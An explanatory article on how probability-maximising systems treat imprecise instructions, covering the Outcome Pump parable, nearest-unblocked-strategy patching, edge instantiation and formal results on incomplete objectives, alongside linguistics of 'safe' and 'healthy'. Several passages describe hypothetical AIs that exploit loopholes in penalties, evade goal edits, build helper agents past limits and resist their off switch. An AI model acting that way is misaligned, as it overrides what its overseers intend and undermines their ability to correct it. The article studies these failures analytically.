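# Probability maximisers and natural-language instructions: what happens to words like "safely" and "as healthy as possible"

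## What is a probability maximiser?

A probability maximiser is a system that picks whichever action makes a stated outcome most likely. The idea comes from decision theory and planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions. Writers on AI safety use it as a simplified picture of a very capable machine with a fixed goal.

People rarely give instructions as exact conditions. They ask a nurse to move a patient "safely", or a doctor to keep the patient "as healthy as possible", and count on the listener to fill in the rest. A probability maximiser only makes the specified outcome as likely as possible, so whatever the speaker left out has no weight in its choice.

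### The rule and its parts

An action is anything the system can do, from a single move to a whole plan. An outcome is a way things may turn out. The system also needs a world-model, meaning its beliefs about how things are and what its actions would cause, and an objective, meaning the rule it uses to rank outcomes or actions. The stated outcome is the condition the system received. The intended outcome is what the speaker wanted, including anything left unsaid.

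Write E for the stated outcome and a for an action. The objective is then:

choose the action a for which P(E | a) is highest.

P(E | a) is the probability, according to the world-model, that E comes about if the system does a. The system chooses an action that scores 0.991 over one that scores 0.990, whatever else the two actions would do.

Software that follows this rule already exists. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one such program, Storm, on a children's board game called Orchard. The players cooperate to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A small version has two apples, two cherries and a raven two steps away. The die is equally likely to land on apple, cherry, raven or basket. A raven result moves the raven a step closer, and a basket, the only result that gives the player a choice, lets them pick any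 fruit.

Suppose that two apples and one cherry remain, the raven has not moved, and the die shows the basket. If the players take an apple, one fruit of each kind is left and they win with probability 19/24, or about 79%. If they take the cherry, two apples are left and the probability is 20/27, or about 74%. Taking the apple is better because three of the four die results bring in a fruit while both kinds remain, but a roll of "cherry" does nothing once the cherries are gone. With E defined as "the players win", the rule therefore selects the apple. Volk and colleagues' model also counts the rounds of play, but the count doesn't affect this choice, so the rule would select a much slower strategy if it won slightly more often.

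*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) presents this objective alongside the more familiar one of maximising expected return, where a designer attaches a reward to each step and the system maximises the average total. A designer who works with rewards can penalise delay or breakage. A system that maximises the probability of E takes these into account only if they are part of the definition of E. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) makes this omission explicit in a problem called MAXPROB, where the planner takes any task that has a goal and a cost for each action, ignores the costs, and maximises the probability of reaching the goal.

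*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a more modest kind of planning, which requires only a plan whose chance of success is at least some threshold τ. If the user asks for 95%, such a planner can stop when it finds a plan that reaches 95%, while a maximiser keeps looking for a better one.

### Why a language model's probabilities are something else

Language models also work with probabilities, which causes confusion. A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, whereas P(E | a) is the probability that action a would bring about E.

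The difference remains even when a program always takes the most probable option. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) presents a method for turning an instruction into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "reach the door and never enter the kitchen". The program builds the formula level by level, filling each open place with the symbol to which the text model assigns the highest probability for that instruction. It would insert "never" before "kitchen" because the sentence probably means "never". The calculation does not cover whether the robot will stay out of the kitchen or what else might happen on the way to the door. Those questions arise only when a planner looks for actions that satisfy the finished formula.

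### From a wish to a result

An instruction changes form several times before it has any effect. A person puts a wish into a sentence, and then a person or a program turns the sentence into a condition that a machine can check. The machine searches for a plan that makes the condition likely to be met, and carrying out the plan produces a result.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on robots, works through the request "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". The robot's software represents the scene with predicates, statements that are either true or false, such as "the book is on the sofa" or "the robot is holding the book". It also has a model of what each action requires and changes. Picking up the book, for example, requires a free gripper and a book within reach. The planner chains the actions together: approach the table, pick up the book, approach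 the sofa, put the book down. Here the action models serve as the world-model, and "the book is on the sofa" is the stated outcome.

As Quartey points out, a condition on the final state does not express every constraint on what happens along the way. Getting to the sofa without crossing some part of the room, for example, requires more than ending up at the sofa. Whoever asked for the book presumably did not want the tablecloth dragged off with it, but the tablecloth does not appear in any predicate.

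Something can be lost at any of these steps. The step from sentence to condition is especially important because the planner works only from the condition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, calls this step a bottleneck because if the software maps an instruction to the wrong formal condition, the planner optimises for the wrong task. A better planner would only reach the wrong result more reliably. One precaution is to have people check the translation. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turns instructions into formulas, and annotators who know formal methods check them before the planner starts. This should catch formulas that misstate the instruction, but it is less likely to catch something the user wanted and left out of the instruction.

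The worry is much older than this software. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, he wrote, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory.

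Wiener's advice applies to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. Users of such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". An owner who visits the bottle factory every week can step in, so the instruction can be much less precise.

### A programmed condition and a spoken instruction

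A programmer who writes a condition by hand has a different problem from a person who talks to a machine, and people arguing about this subject often confuse the two cases.

*Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the programmer's case with the wish to cure cancer. If you typed "cure cancer" into a very powerful optimisation algorithm, you would get an error message, because the algorithm has no goal and no subject matter on which to define one. You would first have to build a model of human cells, necessarily a crude one, and then define a value for the algorithm to maximise. This could be the fraction of model cancer cells that a chemical disrupts, multiplied by the fraction of healthy model cells that it leaves alone. The algorithm would then search for chemicals that score well. The English phrase would play no part in the search, so the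 algorithm could not misread it. If the result was bad, the programmer's formula or cell model did not match the wish.

For a machine that understands speech, by contrast, a spoken sentence is at first only sensory input that its world-model has to explain, according to the same post. The machine traces the sound at the microphone back to the speaker's tongue and larynx, and then to the ideas in the speaker's head. This tells the machine more about the speaker, but to make it obey, its builders must still turn some part of that knowledge into an objective. They have to decide whether to use the literal words, the speaker's likely intention, or something else. In the post's view, a machine that does what people tell it, but not what they mean, would be no easier to build than a helpful one, because there is no natural division between "told" and "meant".

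An objection can therefore be sound in one of these cases and irrelevant in the other. "A clever machine would realise what I meant" is a reasonable objection when the instruction is spoken, but it does not apply to a condition that a programmer typed in as a formula, because the machine then has no sentence to interpret. Likewise, a story about a badly written formula does not show that a machine which interprets English will fail in the same way. A commenter under the post asked who had ever claimed that the literal-minded machine would be easier to build. He noted that the best-known parable in this field makes no such claim, and quoted the passage in which its device turns out not to accept English.

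### The Outcome Pump

That parable comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky begins by sorting genies into three kinds. A person can safely ask the first kind to do whatever that person ought to be wishing for. No wish is safe with the second kind, and the third has too little power or intelligence to do much harm.

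He then describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind but contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects its sensors to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, the user will see heads, because any future with tails never happens. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the requested outcome is too improbable, the pump breaks down before it can happen. Instead of specifying a single outcome, a user can also score outcomes and make a reset less likely for those with higher scores.

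Now your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her, and nobody is within earshot, but you have an Outcome Pump in your pocket. It doesn't take instructions in English, though it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders and have the software pick out the rest of her body. You set the score to her distance from the centre of the building, so that a reset becomes less likely the farther away she is. Then you start the device and, for luck, shout "Get my mother out of the building!"

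At first nothing visible happens, and you watch for a fire engine or a strong passer-by. Then the gas main under the building explodes. Your mother's shattered body flies high into the air, and its distance from the building's former centre increases rapidly.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. The makers set it up so that any future in which the user presses the button is almost certain to reset, expecting this to prevent outcomes the user would badly regret. But if you reach for the button and a burning beam crushes you before you can touch it, that future is still allowed because the button was never pressed.

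The story separates the wish, the sentence expressing it, and the condition given to the pump. The wish was for your mother to go on living, unhurt. The sentence was "Get my mother out of the building!" A human rescuer would have understood it at once, but the pump never received it. The pump received only a condition about her distance from the building. Yudkowsky places the pump among the genies for which no wish is safe, and shows that changing the condition to forbid explosions still allows some other disaster.

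This thought experiment shows that a simple physical measure can differ from the wish behind it, but not how often this would happen. Strictly speaking, the pump also selects among futures rather than choosing actions, and how likely it is to produce an explosion instead of an ordinary rescue depends on the reset probabilities the user sets.

### What the essay does and does not claim

The parable in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of them. Yudkowsky added a note at the head of the essay in May 2024 because many readers had taken the parable as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to grasp what people mean. He denied that he or MIRI had ever thought it would be very hard to get a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to understand or predict human values.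 He wrote that the example is not literally about an AI, and that he would have used an AI if he had meant to say what AIs cannot do. The complexity of human values matters for AI because it affects how much information a builder has to get into the system's goals.

In a longer reply to a reader, Yudkowsky distinguished a system's "belief function" (its world-model) from its "utility function" (its objective). Predicting what people would say about a rescue takes only knowledge, which he expected any superintelligence to have. The essay concerns how much information has to go into the objective. He used 13,333 bits, or that many yes-or-no answers, as a stand-in and said that any figure between a hundred bits and a billion would pose approximately the same problem. He added that he makes no claim in the essay about how hard it would be to put this information into the objective, and that the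 essay is consistent with people simply typing in the 13,333 answers.

This is why the story uses a pump. The device has no beliefs about mothers or fires, so the explosion can't be the result of a misunderstanding, and only the distance measure can be at fault. A machine that understands English is a different case, and people still disagree about whether its understanding would also govern what it does.

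## Why does it choose outcomes nobody wanted?

A probability maximiser ranks plans only by P(E | a), so anything the speaker leaves out of E has zero weight. Two plans that are equally likely to bring about E rank equally, even if one of them also burns down the house next door.

Even a small weight on other outcomes would change this. Suppose the objective were P(E | a) minus w times the probability that the house next door burns down. With w at 0.05, the system would give up as much as five percentage points of P(E) to prevent an otherwise certain fire next door, but with w at zero it would give up nothing. People who ask for something usually care at least a little about many other things and would accept a slightly less certain success to protect them, whereas the maximiser never accepts a lower P(E) to protect anything outside E.

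Leaving things out of an objective may do no harm when the system has very few options. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. If a robot can only fill a cauldron or leave it empty, it will still produce the result its owner wants even if its objective mentions only a full cauldron. Problems arise when the robot has other ways to fill the cauldron, some of which flood the room.

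### Four plans for one rescue

In Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump, a wish to get a mother out of a burning building ends in an explosion. Suppose a probability maximiser has four plans for the same rescue. The probabilities below are made up, only to show how the rule works.

| Plan | P(out) | P(out and alive) | P(out, alive and uninjured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her out | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
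| An explosion hurls her out | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone throws her from a window | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0 |
| The only fire crew abandons another family to fetch her | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

If E is "she is out of the building", the explosion gives E the highest probability, 0.98. Compared with the firefighter, it raises the chance that she gets out by 8 percentage points but lowers the chance that she gets out alive from 86% to zero. The drop doesn't affect the choice because E doesn't include her survival.

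The user changes the wish to "out and alive". The explosion's probability falls to zero, and the throw from the window ranks first at 0.88, just ahead of the diverted crew at 0.87 and the firefighter at 0.86. The mother probably survives the throw, but never without injury. When the user adds "uninjured", the diverted crew ranks first at 0.85. The mother is probably fine, but another family has nobody to put out their fire, because no version of the wish mentioned them.

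Each change to the wish eliminates the plan that prompted it, but the firefighter the user had in mind is never selected. Adding the clause "without taking the crew from anyone else" would select the firefighter, but only because the table has just four rows. A system searching thousands of plans may well find another that meets all the clauses with a probability above 0.80 and does some damage that nobody thought to mention.

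Banning individual plans works no better. Suppose the user keeps the original wish, "she is out", and forbids the explosion. The maximiser then chooses the throw from the window, which gets her out with probability 0.95. If the user forbids that too, it chooses the diverted crew, with probability 0.92. It chooses the firefighter only after the user has banned every other plan.

### Why patches don't converge quickly

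When someone blocks the best option in a search, the next best is often a very similar option that the block does not quite cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

The article illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts to plan how to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and it considers developing one that isn't on the list. They penalise any drug that the AI forces on people, and it plans to build a separate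 machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Later it becomes able to alter brains directly, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

The replacements resemble one another because the penalties don't change which brain state the objective rewards. Heroin scored well because it produced that state, and any other method that produces it still scores almost as well after the programmers penalise heroin. The number of patches they need depends on how many such methods exist, which they can't count in advance.

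This doesn't happen everywhere. Arbital lists three conditions:

- the system searches for whatever leads to its goal;
- the domain is too rich for anyone to check all the alternatives near a blocked option;
- the programmers have no exact definition of what they value in that domain.

Noughts and crosses fails the richness condition. If a programmer bans the centre square, anyone can check that none of the other eight does the same job. Chess is rich enough, but its programmers have an exact definition of winning, so they don't need a growing list of forbidden positions. A rescue from a fire meets all three conditions.

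At least one real program has done this. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, cites Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line, which the rules allowed but players had done only in desperation. The organisers made the swap slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

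The post discusses whether a system could learn from patches instead of merely obeying them. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner tells it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one. A better robot would infer from the early patches that it shouldn't break any vases. The post also raises the more ambitious hope that a system with enough varied patches, such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings", might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children.

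One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes simpler. For example, if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get someone to press the button" fits the evidence very well. The author later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post. Learning from patches avoids an endless list only if the system judges the unlisted cases as its user would.

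Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew a different lesson in the comments on the Arbital article. He agreed that "maximise X, except for these bad solutions" would fail, so he doubted that anyone would build an advanced system that way and expected reasonable people to look for designs that work. He thought the failure of patching was an argument against one approach, not a prediction of what AI developers will do. Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would also maximise something over a rich space once someone spelled out how they worked. If he is right, dropping explicit penalties would not solve the problem.

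### Why the winner is so often a freak

Even before any patching, bad plans come out on top partly because of arithmetic. A plan is acceptable if the user would be content with everything it does. Acceptable plans are only some of all possible plans, so the highest P(E) among them can never exceed the highest P(E) overall. An acceptable plan wins outright only if every unacceptable plan scores lower, and extending the search adds more plans that might beat it.

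Precautions also put acceptable plans at a disadvantage. A firefighter waits until the stairs are safe and carries an elderly woman carefully, and each precaution slightly reduces the chance of getting her out before the roof falls in. The explosion does nothing to protect her, so no precautions reduce its chance of getting her out.

Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* is named for the tendency of the maximum to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions. A solution there looks to us like a very odd example of what we asked for, or not an example at all. He illustrated this with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on machine goals, to train AIs to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would cover everything within its reach with molecular smiley faces.

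A system that maximises the number of smiling faces has a reason to shrink every one of them, because smaller faces leave room for more. We can therefore predict that the faces will be small. Ambiguity alone would not explain this result, because a system that picked at random from everything that counts as a smiling face would pick a strange one only sometimes.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". It need not do this to every unconstrained variable, since one that has no effect on E can stay where it is. A system planning a rescue has no reason to change the wallpaper next door, but it does have a reason to use the gas main, and it will use more gas for as long as doing so raises P(E). A probability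 maximiser has a reason to avoid an extreme, irreversible action only if the action would remove options that could help bring about E.

Even simple searches find solutions that their designers did not anticipate. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The winning design used the circuit tracks on the motherboard as a radio, picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back, without using the capacitor on the chip. The algorithm was not at all clever and the result did no harm, but Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, inferred that a much more capable search would find solutions even further from what its designers had in mind.

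### When an incomplete objective must do harm

These examples don't show how general the problem is. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete objective is bound to leave its user worse off. In the model, the world has L attributes, and the human would like more of each, but the robot's objective covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. The robot changes the world gradually until its score is as high as the resource allows or, if there is no highest score, keeps increasing its score without limit.

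They prove that if the world settles into a final state under this process, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the robot stopped while some unmentioned attribute was still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute a little, spend the freed resource on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it had not reached its maximum. This is the zero-weight argument again, except that the shared resource gives the robot a reason to lower the attributes its objective leaves out.

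Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair.

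For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so the squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. As the robot raises revenue and engagement equally at the expense of the others, utility climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. The robot's score is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so it continues. It stops when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the others are at zero. Its score and true utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

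Here the loss is limited because no attribute goes below zero. The main theorem gives the exact condition for the loss to be unlimited. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds, and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. The condition is guaranteed under one set of assumptions that includes diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses, and the benefit approaches zero.

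The theorem holds whichever search method the robot uses, but only if the objective stays fixed and the robot maximises it fully. A weak optimiser, or one that stops early, may leave its user better off, as the rise from 16 to 20 shows. The model also assumes, without explaining why, that people can't write down everything they value, based on the limits of engineering and human thought. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives this assumption some support from economics, where contracts between people also leave gaps. It treats badly specified rewards as a basic feature of the problem, not merely as poor engineering. Human workers cope with the gaps partly because they consider the consequences of doing what their community thinks is wrong, whether or not the contract mentions it.

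Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the set-up can help. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, and its objective scores the other attributes as the human would, any gain in its score is a real gain for the human. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is for the human to replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because between two checks the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. In that worst case, the human can do no better than switch it off at once and gain nothing. If the robot is also assumed to waste no resources, the human can name the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, let the robot improve them a little, and choose again. In the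 example with starting values of 1 and 7, the human should start with revenue and engagement and stop the robot when all four attributes reach 5. Improvement is certain only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond and doesn't interfere with their control over the objective.

Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. If unmentioned attributes stay constant and the human always names the attributes with the highest and lowest benefit per unit of resource, the process converges on the best possible state. However, the combination requires everything that the separate remedies require.

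### The cauldron that is never certainly full

In the model, more of an attribute always means a higher score. But a condition such as "she is out of the building" is either met or not met. Soares used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, as told in Disney's *Fantasia*, to explain why a maximiser would carry on even after meeting such a condition.

Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom's objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Once the cauldron is full, more water doesn't raise the score. But the broom cannot be certain that it is full, so it has to maximise the expected score, which is 1 × P(full) + 0 × (1 − P(full)), or simply P(full). Even when P(full) is 99.9%, a broom with time and water to spare keeps pouring to raise it further, because the cauldron may have a slow leak, or "full" may require water slightly above the brim.

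*Edge instantiation* extends this example to an artificial agent that builds other agents to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks or somebody removes some water. This raises P(full), the probability that the cauldron is full, from 99.9% to 99.99%. The gain is small, but nothing in the objective counts against building them. Yudkowsky concedes in his talk that a cartoon is not evidence about machines, but the argument rests on the arithmetic of P(full).

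It also depends on P(full) never reaching 1. That holds in any sensible world-model of a real workshop, but in a small formal model a plan may succeed with probability exactly 1. Further pouring then leaves the score unchanged, so the rule ranks stopping and flooding the room equally.

A penalty in the objective would give the broom a reason to stop. If each extra bucket carried a penalty of 0.001 points, the broom would gain nothing by pouring another once it was 99.9% sure of success, because that bucket could add at most 0.001 to its expected score. But the penalty has to cover the right things. Yudkowsky imagines a user who forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays under the limit while building other agents, and they flood the workshop.

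An off switch creates a similar problem. Switching the broom off may lower P(full), so the broom has a reason to prevent that from happening. Suppose Mickey adds a rule that once he has pressed a button, the broom scores 1 for being suspended. The broom then has a reason to get the button pressed if being suspended is easier than filling the cauldron, and a reason to keep Mickey away from the button if filling the cauldron is easier. Soares described an attempt to remove both incentives by giving the two cases equal expected scores. The resulting system behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, and would accept an update that deletes the button from its code.

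### Does a safe wish need a whole morality?

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." When people forbid the explosion, Yudkowsky argues, they imagine it, see that the mother would die, and then write down a prohibition. If they did this for every possible course of events, the wish would become an enormous table of their judgements. They can't shorten the table by listing only the relevant values, because they don't know in advance which ones the system's plan will affect. He asks whether it would be acceptable for the family dog or a convicted murderer to die while fetching help, or for every copy of a Bach fugue to vanish.

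Taken literally, the claim is too strong. "The players win" is a safe objective for a program that can only play a board game. When the only options are the four plans in the table, a wish with four clauses is enough to select the firefighter. The claim holds only if the system has more possible actions than anyone can survey, takes the highest-scoring one without any other restraint, and can't be corrected in time. People must also value many different things that no short formula fully captures, and some of those things must conflict with the wish.

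Finally, the argument assumes that the system does not already give weight to what the speaker meant. This premise follows from the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly capable system can have almost any goal. People who expect a clever machine to follow the intention behind an instruction usually reject the premise or think builders can easily get around it.

If any of these premises fails, a smaller wish may be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results illustrate this for two of the premises. An incomplete objective can produce real gains if the system leaves everything else alone, or if people revise the objective as they go.

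Yudkowsky later considered limited instructions promising. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* discusses an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's, that carries out limited tasks on request. It suggests that describing a safe way to "cure cancer", one that doesn't kill the patients, might be simpler than describing everything people value, though still difficult. In the discussion below the article, Yudkowsky compared a machine that decides for itself what is good in the long run with one that makes a burrito on request, avoids unnecessary side effects and reports any large ones to its user. He thought it more than 50% likely that the first would be much harder to build.

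Someone also has to define "unnecessary side effects." In his talk, Yudkowsky tried measuring them by how far the world departs from what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. A machine that cures cancer under this rule has a reason to make sure the patients die anyway, because that keeps the death statistics the same. Christiano doubted that avoiding side effects would be easier than predicting what the user would call harm. He also thought that this prediction needed much less than a complete account of human values, since predicting that people won't order their own deaths takes no subtle moral knowledge.

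An objective that includes everything people want may still lead to the wrong behaviour if its weights are slightly off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an objective that gives a large reward, M, for the true goal and a small reward for something that is only a means to it. In the paper's main example, a system that stays at the means earns M/20 on average. A system that goes on to the goal collects M but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average is lower. The maximiser therefore stays at the means, even though the objective rewards the goal far more highly.

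## What do "safely" and "as healthy as possible" leave unsaid?

People who add "safely" to an instruction usually want to protect things they haven't listed. Anyone turning the instruction into a stated outcome has to work out what those things are. Linguists and philosophers of language have studied such words for decades, mostly without machines in mind, and their work helps to separate what the word itself means from what a hearer has to infer from the situation.

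### How safe is "safe"?

"Safe" and "healthy" are gradable adjectives, which means that, unlike "prime" in "prime number", they can apply to different degrees. One ladder can be safer than another. The linguists Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), analyse such an adjective as a kind of measurement. "Expensive", for example, matches each thing with its cost. Calling a thing expensive means that its cost is above a standard that depends on a comparison class, the set of similar things the speaker has in mind.

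One example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap by NASA's standards. The sentence "the Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions, but true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles.

Some gradable adjectives depend much less on context. A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, and straight only if it has none. Kennedy and McNally call these adjectives absolute and ones like "expensive" relative. The difference depends largely on whether the adjective's scale has an end. One test is whether the adjective works with "completely", which picks out the top of a scale and so sounds odd where there is no top, as in "completely tall". In one of their examples, a treatment can be "completely safe" but hardly "completely dangerous", because the scale ends where no danger is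 left but has no upper limit on danger. "Healthy" passes the same test, since "completely healthy" is ordinary English and "completely ill" is odd.

The test needs care because "completely" and "totally" sometimes just mean "very". For example, a person can be totally intrigued by bowling while a friend is even more intrigued. But "the line is totally straight, though you can make it straighter" is a contradiction, and "the treatment is completely safe, though you could make it safer" sounds like one too.

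If "safe" works like "straight", a treatment that kills one patient in a million isn't strictly safe, and few treatments are. People call it safe anyway. Kennedy and McNally explain this loose usage with an idea from the linguist Peter Lasersohn, who proposed that each expression has a "pragmatic halo" of things that differ from its strict meaning only in ways speakers ignore. For example, people may call a very large cinema "empty" when it has a handful of people in it. How many people the speaker can ignore depends on the size of the cinema and the audience they expected, and isn't part of the dictionary definition of "empty".

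A nurse who moves a patient "safely" likewise stops taking precautions once the remaining risk is too small to matter on that ward. If E were the strict version, "the patient is in the new bed and nothing has harmed her", a probability maximiser would keep trying to reduce the remaining risk, like the broom with its cauldron.

"Safe" can also be relative. A safe motorcycle is safe for a motorcycle, but may be far more dangerous than a train. Kennedy and McNally allow for this, since they classify an adjective's interpretations and accept that one adjective can have several.

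### Healthy in which respects?

Unlike cost, health is not a single quantity. The linguist Galit Sassoon calls adjectives like "healthy" multidimensional. In her slides *Multidimensional adjectives*, she proposes that a person counts as healthy only if they meet the standard in every relevant dimension, such as blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar. Strictly speaking, someone who is healthy except for having the flu is not healthy. A person counts as sick if they fall short in just one dimension. "Normal" and "typical" work like "healthy", while "abnormal" and "bad" work like "sick".

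The difference shows in which words allow exceptions. "Everyone except Ann" makes sense, but "someone except Ann" doesn't. Similarly, "healthy except for a cough" sounds natural, but "sick except for her blood pressure" doesn't. "Safe" seems to behave like "healthy", because we readily say that a car is safe except for its brakes.

Which dimensions of health count depends on the conversation. A dentist who calls a patient healthy may have looked only at her teeth and gums. This makes it hard to write down a condition for "healthy" that includes every relevant dimension. Each dimension on the list excludes some states, so forgetting one can only make the condition easier to satisfy. If a programmer lists blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar, a patient with failing kidneys can pass.

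"As healthy as possible" is harder still, because it requires ranking states, not just separating healthy from unhealthy ones. In *The type of adjectives*, Sassoon proposes that comparisons with such adjectives can depend either on how many dimensions are in order or on the standards on the dimensions themselves. These two methods can produce different rankings. The scores below are invented, and a score of 6 or more means that the dimension is in order.

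| | Heart | Lungs | Mobility | Dimensions in order | Total, equal weights | Total, heart at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 14.5 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 15 |

If we count the dimensions that meet the standard, the patient is healthier under plan B. If we weight all three dimensions equally, she is healthier under plan A, even though two of them are below standard. Halving the weight given to her heart puts plan B ahead again. If "healthier" requires a better score on every dimension, neither plan makes her healthier than the other.

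A doctor and a patient could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about which plan is healthier, without either of them misusing the word. The totals also give a point of lung function the same weight as a point of mobility, but nothing in English sets those weights. Kennedy and McNally observe that a man can be as wide as he is tall, because width and height are both lengths, but that it makes no sense to call him as wide as he is punctual. Lung function and mobility likewise have no common scale. A retired hill walker and a concert singer would probably weigh them differently.

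### What "possible" covers

The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the standard account of "possible" from the late 1970s onwards. In her view, the range of possibilities covered by words such as "can", "must" and "possible" depends on a phrase of the form "in view of such-and-such", which speakers usually leave out. "The surgeon can't operate tomorrow" may be true in view of the hospital's rota and false in view of her skills and the laws of physics. In Kratzer's later versions, facts that the speakers hold fixed determine the range, and ideals such as the law, people's wishes or the normal course of events rank the possibilities within it.

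Write H(w) for the patient's health in a possible situation w, and R for the situations that the speakers are treating as possible. Then a patient is as healthy as possible if her health equals

the highest value of H(w) for any w in R.

In ordinary conversation, R contains roughly what the people concerned would consider doing. A surgeon who tells a family that the team did everything possible isn't lying just because nobody seized a kidney from a passer-by.

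Suppose ordinary care would bring a patient's health to 80 on some scale, and referring her to a specialist would bring it to 84. Keeping her in a sterile room for the rest of her life would bring it to 90, and transplanting an organ taken from an unwilling stranger would bring it to 95. "As healthy as possible" means 84 if R contains only the options the hospital would consider, but 95 if R contains everything physically possible, in which case the hearer would have to commit a crime to follow the instruction.

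"Keep her healthy" is less sensitive to R than "as healthy as possible". If the standard for "healthy" is 75, ordinary care meets it, however many extreme options someone adds to the range. Under "as healthy as possible", a single extra option can displace everything the speaker had in mind. "Keep her healthy" loses some of this advantage when the instruction goes to a probability maximiser, which looks for whatever makes "healthy" most certain. A sterile room may do that better than ordinary care.

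When a scale has no top, the unrestricted phrase may have no answer. "Build the tower as tall as possible" specifies a definite height only because the site, the budget and the strength of the materials limit R.

In Kratzer's theory, the restriction comes from the context, but the theory doesn't specify what the context excludes. The doctor knows that the stranger's kidney is out of the question because she lives among people who regard it that way, and she couldn't learn this from the meaning of "possible".

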